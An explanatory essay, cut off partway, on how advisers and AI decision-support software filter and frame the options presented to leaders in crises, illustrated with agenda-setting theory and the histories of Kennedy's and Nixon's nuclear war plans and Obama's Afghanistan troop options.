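# How AI decision-support systems shape the options presented to political leaders in crises

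## How options reach a leader in a crisis

An AI decision-support system is software that uses machine learning to give a human decision-maker assessments, predictions, options or recommendations, without carrying out the decision itself. Armed forces use such systems to sort intelligence and plan operations, and the results can reach the presidents and prime ministers who decide on war. In a crisis, a leader chooses from the options officials put forward, which are always far fewer than the actions the state could take. Before the leader sees them, analysts, planners, commanders and aides have identified possible actions, assessed them, discarded some and worded the rest. Software can now do part of each of these tasks. It may strengthen or weaken advisers' influence over the leader's choice, or shift that influence to the people who build and configure the software. Almost none of the public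 evidence on this question concerns the options presented to heads of government, and most comes from military staffs lower down or from experiments.

Advisers influenced leaders long before the software existed. *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) describes crises in which leaders keep final authority while advisers filter information, frame options and argue for policies. Advisers work through counsel, political pressure and agenda control, the power to decide which options go forward and in what order. Agenda control is easiest to see by following a single option up to the leader.

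### From raw intelligence to the president

The chain through which options reach an American president is unusually well documented. *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reconstructs it partly from interviews with former national security advisers, regional commanders and Pentagon planners. Most interviewees held senior positions and had taken part in the disputes they describe, and few were junior analysts or planners.

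Suppose satellites photograph missile launchers moving towards an ally's border, and one possible response is a single night of air strikes on the launchers. The option begins with intelligence analysts, who pick a few images out of thousands, judge that the shapes are launchers and not decoys, and write a paragraph that states their level of confidence. No one above them sees the images they leave unopened. They may also leave out a colleague's dissenting view, and an aide who later shortens the paragraph can cut the level of confidence.

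The paragraph goes to the combatant command, the regional headquarters that would fight the war. Its planners turn a rough idea into a worked-out option, which the military calls a course of action. It specifies what the force would do, with which units, in what order and to what end. In a sudden emergency they start from existing contingency plans and plan from scratch only where none exists, so an option that resembles an old plan is easier to develop. Under military doctrine, commanders should develop several courses of action, but Davidson and colleagues found that they often have time for only one preferred course and sketchier "high" and "low" variants, and civilians can wait weeks even for these. The air strikes might survive as the low variant, with one page of analysis compared with forty for the commander's preferred course. The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint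 Planning*, the American military's planning manual, added a requirement for multiple feasible options at this level, but commands may still lack the planners or time to develop them.

The Joint Staff in the Pentagon comes next. It works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the president's principal military adviser. A regional command does not know what other regions need and may ask for more aircraft than the military can spare. The Joint Staff can reduce the request or explain what other regions would lose. But it often just passes a White House request to the regional command, and the president may then get one commander's view without learning how the deployment would affect the rest of the world.

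The civilian staff of the Secretary of Defense also reviews military plans in detail, which can add weeks or months. A former senior Pentagon official said these civilians and the Joint Staff try to agree before they take anything to the White House, because they have two votes if they agree but cancel each other out if they don't. A real dispute over whether the strikes would work can therefore end inside the Pentagon without the president ever hearing of it.

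The option then moves up through the committees of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. Assistant secretaries discuss it first, then deputies, then cabinet members. Each department answers directly to the president, so these committees often have to work by consensus and can soften a proposal that one department dislikes. Regional commanders have no seat on the deputies' committee, so perhaps nobody there knows that the strikes will work only if they happen before the launchers reach the forest.

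### Five tests for a course of action

Planners discard options as well as building them. American joint doctrine sets five tests of validity, and a course of action that fails one of them should go no further:

- Adequate: it can accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance.
- Feasible: the force can carry it out with the time, space and resources available.
- Acceptable: the likely gain justifies the cost and the risk.
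- Distinguishable: it differs substantially from the other courses of action.
- Complete: it answers who, what, where, when, how and why.

All five requirements take judgement to apply. The air strikes are adequate if the mission is to delay an attack by a week and inadequate if it is to end the missile threat, so the wording of the objective can determine whether they are judged adequate before anyone considers how many aircraft are available. A set of options made up of one plan, a larger version and a smaller version may not meet the requirement that options be distinguishable.

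Feasibility gives the specialist the most room for judgment. If the strikes need twelve tanker aircraft within two days and the planner finds eight, the planner can fairly call the option "not feasible." But four more tankers may be standing by in another region, and the president might gladly accept the risk of moving them. By ruling the option out on logistical grounds, the planner has made a choice about national priorities, perhaps without noticing. No civilian can object, because the option never appears in the briefing.

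A whole category of action can be left out in a similar way. James Steinberg, a deputy national security adviser under Bill Clinton, recalled that in the late 1990s the chairman of the Joint Chiefs "simply did not want to provide options" against transnational terrorism, including al-Qaeda. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to officers' general reluctance to plan for contingencies with no clearly achievable end. The administration largely delegated the job to the CIA.

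### Five ways of shaping the choice

Even when acting in good faith, advisers can shape a leader's choice by withholding information, limiting the options, framing them, controlling the timing and hiding uncertainty.

Withholding information is the bluntest way to influence a leader's choice. If the leader never hears that an enemy's missile launchers may be decoys, or that an ally has privately asked for restraint, even a sensible choice will be based on a false picture of the situation.

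An adviser can narrow a leader's choices by leaving out options, without distorting the facts. A former member of the State Department's planning staff complained that the military offers two options, "nonintervention or World War III". A leader can ask for something in between, but nobody has planned it, and the crisis may not leave time to start.

A framing effect is a shift in what people choose caused only by how the options are described, while the facts and the list of options stay the same. For example, "a 95 per cent chance that every pilot returns" and "one chance in twenty of losing at least one pilot" describe the same raid. The order of the options and the contrast between them also matter. A plan can look moderate because it is presented between a reckless one and a feeble one.

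When a request for options sits in the Pentagon for weeks, White House staff suspect officers of "slow-rolling" them. Davidson and colleagues answer that detailed planning takes that long. Either explanation can be correct, depending on the case, and a president can rarely tell which one applies. Delay can also start in the White House. Crisis planning for Syria began in March 2011 and ran for two years while the White House declined to settle on a course, and many options became unusable as conditions in the country changed. After 25 months, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Martin Dempsey, wrote a public letter to a senator that set out five options, with the end state, costs and risks of each. Many civilians had been waiting for a short document like this.

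Advisers hide uncertainty when they give a leader a single figure instead of a range. Estimates in 1992 that an intervention in Bosnia would take 400,000 troops "paralyzed" the Clinton administration. Davidson and colleagues attribute such large figures to a professional ethic under which officers, if they must err, should overstate the threat. This caution is defensible, but leaders who receive only the total cannot see how much of it is expected need and how much is safety margin, so they cannot decide to accept a smaller margin.

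Leaders and their aides narrow some of the options themselves. They sometimes order the Pentagon not to plan for an event because having a plan would be embarrassing. When George W. Bush was considering a humanitarian intervention in Darfur, military advisers would not discuss options without a formal request. White House officials assumed that a formal request would leak at once, so they never sent one, and Bush was left without military options to consider. This is closer to what Jost and colleagues call political pressure than to agenda control, though the effect on the president's options was the same.

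### Principals and agents

Economists and political scientists analyse such situations as a relation between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who performs it and may have different aims. Davidson and colleagues call the American national security system a classic case, in which the president is the principal and the agents belong to a system of roughly three million people, whose organisations each have their own interests and incentives. The relation repeats at every link in the chain of command. For example, the planner is the commander's agent, and the commander is the defence secretary's.

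Officers and civilians can both be loyal and do their jobs properly, yet want different options presented to a leader. Officers prefer overwhelming force because they expect it to bring faster victory and fewer casualties. Civilians prefer the smallest and least visible deployment, partly because the public at home will judge them on it.

Legal authority lets a president reject every option, order new ones and dismiss the general, but the president still cannot easily check a claim that something is "not feasible", because most of the people able to check it work for the organisation that made it. This is an information asymmetry, meaning that advisers know things relevant to the decision that the leader does not know and cannot easily verify. An order for more options goes back down the same chain, takes days, and may produce options based on the same assumptions. The process is also circular,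 because officers want a clear objective before they plan, while presidents want to know what each objective would require before they commit to one.

Jost and colleagues point out that leaders can push back by redesigning the process. In his second term, Bush held regular video conferences with the head of Central Command, the headquarters running the war in Iraq. The calls gave him a direct source of information, but they left many National Security Council officials uninformed and bypassed the Joint Staff, whose job includes weighing one war's demands against other demands.

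### What the power to propose is worth

Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) models the value of agenda control in local spending referendums. An official (the "agenda setter") puts one spending proposal to the voters. If they reject it, they get a fallback amount set in advance by law. The same logic works with a single leader in place of the voters.

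Suppose a scale measures the use of force, with 0 as inaction. The leader's ideal is 20, the adviser's is 60, and the leader judges any outcome only by its distance from 20. If the adviser offers a single proposal and rejecting it means inaction, the leader will accept anything up to 40, which is as far from 20 as inaction is. An adviser who knows this will propose exactly 40, and the leader will freely approve twice the force he or she wanted.

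If the crisis worsens, doing nothing might become as bad for the leader as an outcome at −20. (The negative number measures how bad inaction is, not an amount of force.) Inaction is then 40 points from the leader's ideal, so the leader will accept proposals up to 60, and the adviser gets everything he wants. In general, if the leader's ideal is L and inaction counts as q, which is below L, the leader accepts proposals up to 2L − q. The adviser proposes that limit or his own ideal, whichever is lower.

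| Value of inaction | Most force the leader accepts | Adviser's proposal | Distance from leader's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| −10 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| −20 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| −40 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

Romer and Rosenthal's central result is that the setter gains more when the fallback is worse. They used this to make a testable prediction about Oregon, where state law tied each school district's automatic budget to its spending in 1916. Other things being equal, districts with a small automatic budget should approve larger budgets than other districts.

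In a crisis, unlike in Oregon, no statute fixes what happens if the leader does nothing, so the leader relies on advisers to estimate it. An adviser who persuades the leader that inaction is worth −20, when it is really worth 0, raises the limit from 40 to 60 even though the situation itself hasn't changed. I think this is the most useful result of the arithmetic for crises, and it is a reason to examine the forecasts attached to "do nothing" as closely as the options themselves.

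If someone else can credibly offer 20, the leader takes it and the adviser loses the advantage. Even an imperfect rival helps, since an offer of 30 caps the outcome at 30 because the leader will no longer accept anything more than 10 points from the ideal. But if the first adviser's staff can declare the rival option infeasible and nobody can check, the adviser regains the monopoly. Romer and Rosenthal traced the setter's power to "barriers to entry" in the formulation of alternatives, and left open whether competition between setters would eliminate that power entirely.

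The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes a single decision, with no later one in which a resentful leader could take revenge. Preferences have a single peak on a single scale, the adviser knows them, and everyone is certain what each option will do. The leader cannot amend the proposal or send it back. Real crises violate all of these assumptions to some degree. For example, a blockade and a cyberattack cannot be placed on a single scale, and an adviser who needs the president's trust next month has a reason for restraint today. The model's numbers are therefore a guide to the direction of an effect, but they do not measure its size.

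*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) drops the assumption that the proposer knows what the other side will refuse. An uncertain proposer may do better with a menu than with a single offer. When a veto is a serious risk, the best menu can range from inaction to the proposer's favourite option, and the person with the veto then often gets exactly what he or she wants, which in the example above is 20. Under other conditions, the proposer does best to leave out the low end and offer perhaps 30 to 60, or to offer only 60. In theory, then, a leader can gain from keeping some preferences private, which is hard to reconcile with a planning doctrine under which the president is supposed to state the objective first.

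### What AI decision-support systems do

Computers have helped with this work since the 1970s. Early decision-support systems relied on intricate decision trees, to which developers gradually added more expert knowledge (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). A tree might contain the rule "if fewer than twelve tankers are available, reject". An official who distrusted the answer could, in principle, find the branch that produced it. With machine learning, a system instead learns patterns from large amounts of data, without anyone writing them down. Such systems can handle photographs, intercepted calls and free text, but there may be no single readable rule that explains why an option ranked low.

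Current systems do four main kinds of work. They fuse data from many sensors into one picture. They recognise objects and predict what may happen next. They generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. They also draft briefings and reports using large language models, which are AI systems trained on text and able to summarise, analyse and propose actions in ordinary language. One product may combine several of these with older methods. MetaConstellation, from the American data company Palantir, merges satellite, radar, acoustic and social media data and takes questions in plain English. By the company's account, it also sends alerts according to rules that users write.

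Wood and colleagues list the usual objections, including framing effects and automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. They mainly argue that a criticism of one type of system may not hold for another. Their survey of types of military system relies on public descriptions, some written by vendors, so it shows where software could enter the chain but not what has reached a president.

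The effect of an AI system on the options depends on the stage at which it is used. At the intelligence stage, an image-recognition system might flag launchers that a tired analyst would have missed, or it might label decoys as launchers and pass the error up to everyone above. At the combatant command, software that generates courses of action could produce ten where planners now have time for one. If it then ranks them by expected losses and displays the top three, the choice of that criterion limits the options, and a contractor may have made that choice when configuring the software a year earlier. On the Joint Staff, a system with worldwide data on forces could show that an option judged "not feasible" would be feasible with four tankers from another region, provided that someone sets it up to report options that narrowly fail.

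Closer to the top, the work mostly involves text. A language model that condenses forty pages to one for the National Security Council staff can mention launchers but omit the warning that the assessment is low confidence, as a hurried aide can. A leader's own office could also question such a system without going through the chain. That would give the office a second source of options, but the system's claims about tankers and timing would still depend on data from the Pentagon.

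## American nuclear war plans under Kennedy and Nixon

In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, tried to give President Kennedy a second source of options. His memorandum, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961), used the Pentagon's own figures and a rough calculation to outline a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The papers from this episode, and from the search for smaller nuclear strike options under Richard Nixon, are evidence from the highest level of decision-making, because they concern plans that officers presented to two presidents. Censors have cut target numbers, weapon yields and sometimes whole pages from these papers.

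West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany. In June 1961 Kennedy met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna, and the Soviets demanded a German peace treaty by December, which put Western access to the city in doubt. The Berlin Wall went up in August. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) says Kennedy gave West Berlin's security top priority but badly wanted to avoid a war over it. American plans for a fight began with small moves on the ground and grew in scale. If Soviet forces overpowered each of these, the next step was general nuclear war, for which the United States had a single plan.

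### One plan in fourteen sizes

That plan was SIOP-62, the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, which took effect in April 1961. A joint planning staff near Omaha, Nebraska, wrote it. The staff's director, General Thomas Power, also commanded Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force. Most of the staff were officers from that command, according to *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007).

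The planners started with more than 80,000 potential targets and cut the list to 3,729. Many of these were close together, so about 1,060 aim points covered them all. According to Kaysen, the planners gave each target points for its importance, roughly 5 million in all, and placed the aim points to destroy as many targets as possible in each cluster. These points determined how much a factory counted relative to an airfield. Kennedy's briefers told him only that the staff had "analyzed, screened and finally reduced" the list.

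The number of weapons assigned to each aim point depended on how sure the planners wanted to be of hitting it. By Kaysen's figures, the average weapon had a 56.8 per cent chance of arriving and exploding. If weapons fail independently, two of them give a chance of 1 − 0.432², or 81 per cent, that at least one explodes. Three give 92 per cent and four give 97 per cent. President Eisenhower had set a minimum of 75 per cent in February 1960, which two average weapons would have met. The planners reached an average of about 85 per cent, and for targets that directly threatened the United States they aimed for 95 per cent. Each increase in certainty required more bombs for the same place, all of which would explode there if everything worked, and critics inside the government called this overkill.

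According to Burr (2020), *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, the planning staff in Omaha found a use for every weapon the armed services supplied, and no one in the Defense Department had the authority to assess the plan or question whether it needed so many weapons. Eisenhower approved the plan although its destructiveness dismayed him.

In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that the full attack would kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population, or 108 million people out of 217 million, along with 104 million people in China and 2.6 million in Poland. Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group, published the figures. (The Soviet numbers don't quite agree, since 54 per cent of 217 million is 117 million.) China would have suffered these losses even if it had stayed out of the war. Kaysen pointed out that the Soviet estimates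 covered only the first 72 hours and that official evaluations customarily left out American and allied losses, although planners expected at least 16 million American casualties. The plan also offered little protection, since the Joint Chiefs expected to severely damage only 42 per cent of Soviet strategic forces even if the United States struck first.

### The briefing of 13 September 1961

The text of Kennedy's briefing survives as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), without the slides or any record of his reply. The briefers told him the plan had 14 options. Option 1 was the alert force of 1,004 bombers and missiles, carrying 1,685 weapons and ready for immediate launch. Option 7 raised the number of bombers and missiles to 1,658 after six hours of preparation. Option 14 needed at least 14 hours and used the entire force of 2,244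 bombers and missiles, with 3,267 weapons. Kaysen, who worked from other papers, counted 16 options and slightly different forces. All 14 options were the same attack at different stages of readiness, so they amounted to little more than one under the doctrinal test that courses of action must differ substantially.

Kennedy had some choice. He could order the attack in retaliation or as a pre-emptive strike, and he could spare countries in Eastern Europe, though not their air defences. The Joint Chiefs also conceded that he could hold back a whole category of targets, such as cities. But they told him the plan was "designed for execution as a whole" and that carrying out only part of it would mean accepting "certain grave risks".

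Military planners gave technical reasons against limited options. Early strikes would knock out Soviet air defences so that later bombers could get through, and removing some strikes would leave those bombers exposed. Once the order had gone out, the staff had no way to rework the plan quickly. Most weapons that a president held back might not survive on their bases long enough to be used later. After a Soviet attack, communications would be so disordered that only a simple response would work, and too many options would cause confusion. The Joint Chiefs also thought a partial attack would achieve little, because the Soviets might not recognise it as partial and fallout would still kill many millions.

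Some of these limits were real. Kaysen thought American missiles were too unreliable for a surprise attack, and he described the American command system as vulnerable. The argument about casualties was weaker. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were military, and many were near cities, so attacking all 800 would have killed millions, but the briefers did not discuss attacking only 80. They considered a smaller strike only as the full plan with parts removed, which made it look dangerous and pointless.

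### Who had seen the plan

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who worked on nuclear planning at the Pentagon in 1961, told Democracy Now! that very few civilians ever saw the plans and that even the Joint Chiefs had trouble getting the targets from Strategic Air Command. The Intercept (2021) recounts a passage from his 2017 book, *The Doomsday Machine*, in which he arranges for the Joint Chiefs to be asked, over Kennedy's signature, how many people the plans would kill. Hertsgaard's *The Secret Daniel Ellsberg Really Worries About* quotes the book's answer as 600 million.

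All this comes from Ellsberg's memoir, published decades after the events. Documents support other parts of his story. In 1983 the Joint Chiefs declassified a copy of the draft *Basic National Security Policy (BNSP)* that he wrote in May 1961, and Burr credits him with drafting a Pentagon memorandum of the same month that pressed commanders for selective nuclear options. The figure of 600 million deaths is harder to reconcile with the record, because the Joint Chiefs' estimates of June 1961 add up to about 215 million for the Soviet Union, China and Poland. Slower deaths from fallout and deaths in neighbouring countries could explain part of the gap.

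The documents support a narrower claim about secrecy than Ellsberg's. Eisenhower's defence secretary approved SIOP-62, and Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, criticised it. By September 1961 Kaysen had target counts by category, failure rates and casualty forecasts. But on Burr's account, civilians had no regular right to examine the planners' work and make them change it. Even Army and Navy commanders had little effect. They complained of excessive destruction and feared that fallout would reach their own troops and friendly populations, but Power was unimpressed and decided to continue under his existing instructions.

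### Kaysen's alternative

One of Kaysen's criticisms concerned false alarms. If the bombers took off on a mistaken warning, they would fly for about six hours before reaching the line where they needed a further order to go on. If the president recalled them there, they would need roughly eight hours on the ground before they could fly again, and in the meantime the United States would be weaker than usual. Kaysen worried that the Soviets could exploit this with a feint. He also worried that American leaders, knowing a recall would weaken the country, would be reluctant to admit that an alarm was false.

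He also thought the plan did not fit the crisis. He asked whether killing more than a third of the Soviet population was really the next step if Soviet troops threw back a three-division attack towards Berlin, and whether the president would be ready to take it. A nuclear attack that large would also be impossible to hide and would leave nothing in reserve to bargain with.

Kaysen traced the plan's rigidity to the planners' beliefs as well as their equipment. They expected the Soviets to attack cities whatever the United States did, so they saw no reason to be selective. They defined winning as the enemy losing a larger share of its people and industry than the United States did. They also feared that news of a more flexible plan would leak and tempt the Soviets to attack. The plan presents none of these beliefs as an assumption that a president could question. Kaysen also complained that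 the evaluations gave a single set of results instead of a range.

Kaysen's own option began with 88 aim points: 46 home bases for Soviet bombers, 26 staging bases for their flights to the United States, and 16 points at no more than eight missile sites. Bombers could hit the staging bases an hour later, which left 62 points for the first wave. A third of those, 21, lay close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both. So 41 bombers had to get through, and if a quarter dropped out on the way, 55 had to set off for Soviet airspace. They would fly low, cross the border at many different places and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. Kaysen estimated that this first raid would kill fewer than a million people in the Soviet Union, perhaps about half a million. The United States would keep most of its force back and tell Khrushchev that his cities were safe as long as he spared American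 ones.

Kaysen's plan depended on a great deal going right. He called his allowance for lost bombers "quite arbitrary", and it assumed that Soviet air defences would shoot down none of them. He admitted that there might be more missile sites than he had counted, that the bombers might have moved to other bases and that Soviet submarines might already be at sea. He estimated that even a few megatons landing on American cities would kill between 5 and 13 million Americans, far more than his estimate of Soviet deaths. Twenty-five years later, in an interview for the WGBH television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he described the work as very crude. He said that he and Harry Rowen, the Pentagon official who worked on it with him, had wanted to see what such a plan would look like and did not think it a good idea to carry it out.

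Kaysen also framed the choice himself. The raid was appalling compared with making no nuclear attack, but he wrote that the choice "may be between 'go' and SIOP-62". SIOP-62 was about as bad as a fallback could be, so it made the raid look attractive, as in the agenda-setter model.

General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, passed the memorandum to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer, on 6 September. The Joint Chiefs had it a week before they briefed Kennedy, and their long defence of the plan as a single whole may have been partly a reply to it. Burr reports that Taylor gave Kennedy a summary on 19 September and, on the same day, sent Lemnitzer questions that reflected the president's concerns. He asked whether an attack could leave out cities, China or Eastern Europe, whether a limited first strike would be feasible, and what a false alarm would do.

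Power met Kennedy the next day. The brief surviving record contains nothing about an alternative plan. Power doubted the intelligence estimate that the Soviets had only about 20 launch pads for long-range missiles, and he recommended striking first if nuclear war became inevitable. Kennedy asked how quickly the Soviets could launch. Lemnitzer reported a week later that a fuelled missile with its crew on alert needed 5 to 10 minutes, while a cold, unfuelled one could take three hours. Kaysen's raid might hit the unfuelled missiles before they launched, but probably not the fuelled ones.

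Lemnitzer answered the criticism on 11 October. He thought SIOP-62 "far better than anything previously in existence". He accepted the need for flexibility but said American forces were too vulnerable to allow much of it, and he promised improvements in the next plan. He did not object to striking first, which was already part of American planning. Burr reads the reply as a tacit rejection that left Kennedy with no military alternative to the massive attack, and he could not establish whether Taylor told the president about it. Kaysen had also drafted an order for the military to prepare detailed alternatives, with ranges and confidence levels for each forecast, and to report progress by 25 September. Before anyone had to choose, Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October.

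The next plan, SIOP-63, offered more choice. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, pressed for attacks that avoided cities, and the Joint Chiefs sent the Omaha staff more detailed instructions. Eight months later the staff had built five attack options, which came into force in August 1962, shortly before the Cuban missile crisis. Burr stresses that the options remained massive, with about 80 weapons for greater Moscow alone. The planners' official history recorded their concerns that nobody could know whether the Soviets would spare cities in return, and that the communications needed to control a selective war would probably not survive its opening.

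### Nixon and Kissinger ask for something smaller

Nixon heard his first briefing on the plan at the Pentagon on 27 January 1969, a week after taking office. Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, describes what he and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, learned. The plan still had the structure of 1962, built from three tasks:

- Alpha: destroy Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces outside cities, along with the highest military and political command centres.
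- Bravo: destroy other military forces outside cities, such as barracks and airfields.
- Charlie: destroy nuclear forces inside cities and 70 per cent of urban industry.

The president could choose among five combinations. Burr gives their size in 1971:

| Attack | Tasks | Weapons | Installations targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | Alpha | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Pre-emptive | Alpha, Bravo | 3,500 | 2,200 |
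| Pre-emptive | Alpha, Bravo, Charlie | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | Alpha, Bravo | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory | Alpha, Bravo, Charlie | 4,000 | 6,400 |

The president could also exempt whole countries, or spare the command centres in Moscow and Beijing so that someone would be left to negotiate with. These alternatives were more genuine than the 14 options of 1961, but the smallest used about as many weapons as the whole of SIOP-62.

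The attack options startled both men, partly because they thought no one would believe a threat to use them in a crisis over Europe, Asia or the Middle East. In May Nixon took part in an exercise aboard the flying command post. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that the president "asked a lot of questions", especially about how many people would be killed.

Kissinger spoke of "smaller packages" at a National Security Council meeting in February 1969. In July he told Nixon that he wanted "more discriminating options than the present SIOP". But the formal request he then sent to the Pentagon asked mainly how well American forces could deter and withstand various kinds of Soviet attack, and did not explicitly mention the SIOP or discriminating options. In a separate report that year, the Joint Chiefs said the SIOP was fine as it was and that changing it would weaken it.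 Kissinger scrawled "What does this mean?" on the covering memorandum.

In July 1970 Kissinger called the nuclear war plan a "horror strategy" and asked Nixon to order a study, but Nixon was not enthusiastic. A few weeks later the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, commissioned his own analysis, which the Joint Chiefs finished in April 1971. It took another panel, which Laird set up in early 1972 under John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, to work out what limited nuclear options might be. In June 1972 Kissinger was still warning that the lack of smaller plans could leave the government "paralyzed in a crisis". Several departments carried out a further study in 1973.

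On 17 January 1974, almost five years after the first briefing, Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242). It directed the Pentagon to prepare a "wide range of limited nuclear employment options" that would show an enemy both seriousness and restraint. In April the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, gave the planners instructions for carrying it out, which described large attacks in detail but limited ones only in general terms. The resulting plan, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976 and, according to Burr's later account, included no limited strikes.

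### Refusal, difficulty and doubt

Some of the delay looks deliberate. After Kissinger visited Strategic Air Command's headquarters for more briefings in March 1970, its commander, General Bruce Holloway, cabled Washington that his staff had "deliberately not gone into" certain aspects of the plan. The cable shows that officers withheld information from the president's closest adviser on the subject, but their motive is unclear. They may have wanted to stop limited options, or to protect details he had no need to see. There is stronger evidence of resistance under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Burr found that commanders followed the presidents' guidance loosely at best, and that options supposed to spare cities would actually have destroyed them, which civilian officials took years to discover.

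Limited strikes were also hard to plan and control. A Pentagon study that Kissinger requested in July 1969 found that the United States could carry out a prepared attack well, but that its command centres were neither capable enough nor well enough protected to direct a limited nuclear war. The main centre at the Pentagon and its alternate in Maryland would not have survived an attack. Schlesinger argued in 1972 that limited strikes needed far more accurate missiles. The director of the Joint Staff told Kissinger's committee in August 1973 that new options could take up to two years, partly because nobody yet knew which targets mattered most. These obstacles were real, but a general who wanted to stall would have cited them too, so the documents rarely establish an individual's motive.

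Other officials doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited, and many of them had no stake in bombers or military budgets. In May 1969 the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, R. Jack Smith, called a limited Soviet nuclear attack the "least likely contingency". The agency's director, William Colby, warned Kissinger in 1973 that the Soviets might escalate through a misunderstanding. Later that year Winston Lord, one of Kissinger's close advisers, signed a paper warning that limited options could weaken deterrence and make leaders overconfident. Kissinger wrote on it that it was a good paper but that he disagreed with much of it. Burr also quotes General John Meyer, then head of Strategic Air Command, who doubted that the Soviets would see any attack of more than a few missiles as limited. Meyer may have said this because he believed it or because it suited his command, but the CIA and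 the State Department had reached similar conclusions.

The White House caused some of the delay. In April 1973 Meyer said that designing limited options would require a presidential directive, and there was none yet. Kissinger had been asking for studies, some of them partly to keep the departments busy and out of his way. The years before 1974 are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a president gives an order.

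Nixon signed a directive and Schlesinger turned it into instructions, but the plan that followed still had no limited strikes. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, learned in 1977 that the Joint Chiefs had created only a few limited options. In 2007 Burr wrote that presidents got such options in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but in 2020 he described the attack options available after Carter's 1980 directive as all large-scale. On either account, a presidential directive was not enough to produce limited options. McNamara's 1962 changes had gone further because the Joint Chiefs wrote detailed instructions for the planning staff, though even then none of the five options was small. Civilians in the Pentagon gained some control over the planning only in the mid-1980s, and the first thorough civilian review came after the Cold War.

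Kaysen and Rowen, two civilians working outside the planning staff, outlined a new option that summer, mainly because they started from the newest intelligence on how few long-range missiles the Soviets had. Officers still controlled the work of turning the outline into orders for bomber crews, and the plan went no further. The two men were looking for a plan that would kill fewer people, and this led them to a first strike, because a raid on airfields and missile sites can succeed only while the bombers and missiles are still there.

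### Whether more options are safer

Some of Kaysen's colleagues objected at the time. In the interview with WGBH, he explained their argument that making a plan is the first step towards using it, and that people are much less likely to do what they have not planned. A president who would never order SIOP-62 might order a strike by 41 bombers or a handful of missiles, especially if advisers presented it as the moderate course. Lord's warning about overconfidence also applies here.

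Kaysen replied that his critics had considered only one of two possible errors. The other was to plan only for an enormous strike, which might make that strike more likely. Kissinger went further in August 1973 and said that having no option except killing 80 million people was "the height of immorality". Supporters also claimed that smaller strikes would deter better. General Richard Yudkin, who worked on the Air Force's studies of selective nuclear attacks, argued in 1969 that such attacks would make American commitments to allies more believable.

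Both sides can be right, because a small nuclear option can make a president's first move less deadly but also make nuclear use more likely. Whether it reduces expected deaths depends on how often a small strike would turn into a large one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a president who has only the full plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it in a crisis, and that it would kill 100 million people. Suppose also that a small option, which would kill 1 million, replaces the full plan as the president's first move but raises the chance of using nuclear weapons to 5 in 1,000. Expected deaths fall if fewer than about one in five small strikes escalate to the full exchange, and rise if more do. That threshold is lower if the small option makes nuclear use even more likely.

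No war has tested that escalation rate. Kissinger expected the Soviets to look for excuses not to escalate. In August 1974, seven months after Nixon signed NSDM-242, the CIA judged in a study summarised by Burr that the Soviets might develop limited nuclear options for a war in Europe or with China, but were less likely to adopt them for intercontinental strikes. Kaysen had once answered the question of how small a useful nuclear strike could be, but in 1986 he told WGBH that he was no longer sure it had a sensible answer.

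## The Afghanistan troop options of 2009 and the Soleimani strike of 2020

Kennedy and Nixon wanted nuclear options smaller than any their planners had written. Barack Obama and Donald Trump each received a list of conventional options that reportedly included one so extreme that officials did not expect him to choose it. Obama rejected that option and complained about the whole list, while Trump ordered the extreme option he was given. In both cases, defence secretaries and generals presented the options directly to the president. The evidence is weaker than the declassified nuclear papers because it comes mostly from journalists quoting unnamed officials and from participants' memoirs.

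### Obama asks for real options

The argument over Afghanistan began almost as soon as Obama took office. The commander there and General David Petraeus, the head of Central Command, asked for 30,000 more troops. Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, endorsed the figure, which came from a long study begun under George W. Bush. According to Davidson and colleagues, the request surprised Obama's new appointees, and some senior officers on the National Security Council staff doubted the calculations. A new review found that only 13,000 were needed immediately. The White House asked for another calculation, Mullen protested that the military had prepared its request carefully, and the next estimate was 17,000. Obama approved that number and later added 4,000. By then the White House distrusted the Pentagon's figures.

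That autumn General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander, warned that the United States would lose the war without more troops and a different strategy. Accounts of the options that followed differ slightly. Davidson and colleagues list three: 20,000 troops for a "hybrid" plan built around counterterrorism, 40,000 for a counterinsurgency campaign, and 85,000 for a fuller version of that campaign. At the time, ABC News' *The President's 3 Options on Afghanistan Troops* listed no more troops, 40,000, or far more than 40,000. On 11 November the Los Angeles Times' *Obama, war council to review Afghanistan troop options* (2009) described four options, from fewer than 10,000 troops to as many as 40,000. The list probably changed during the review.

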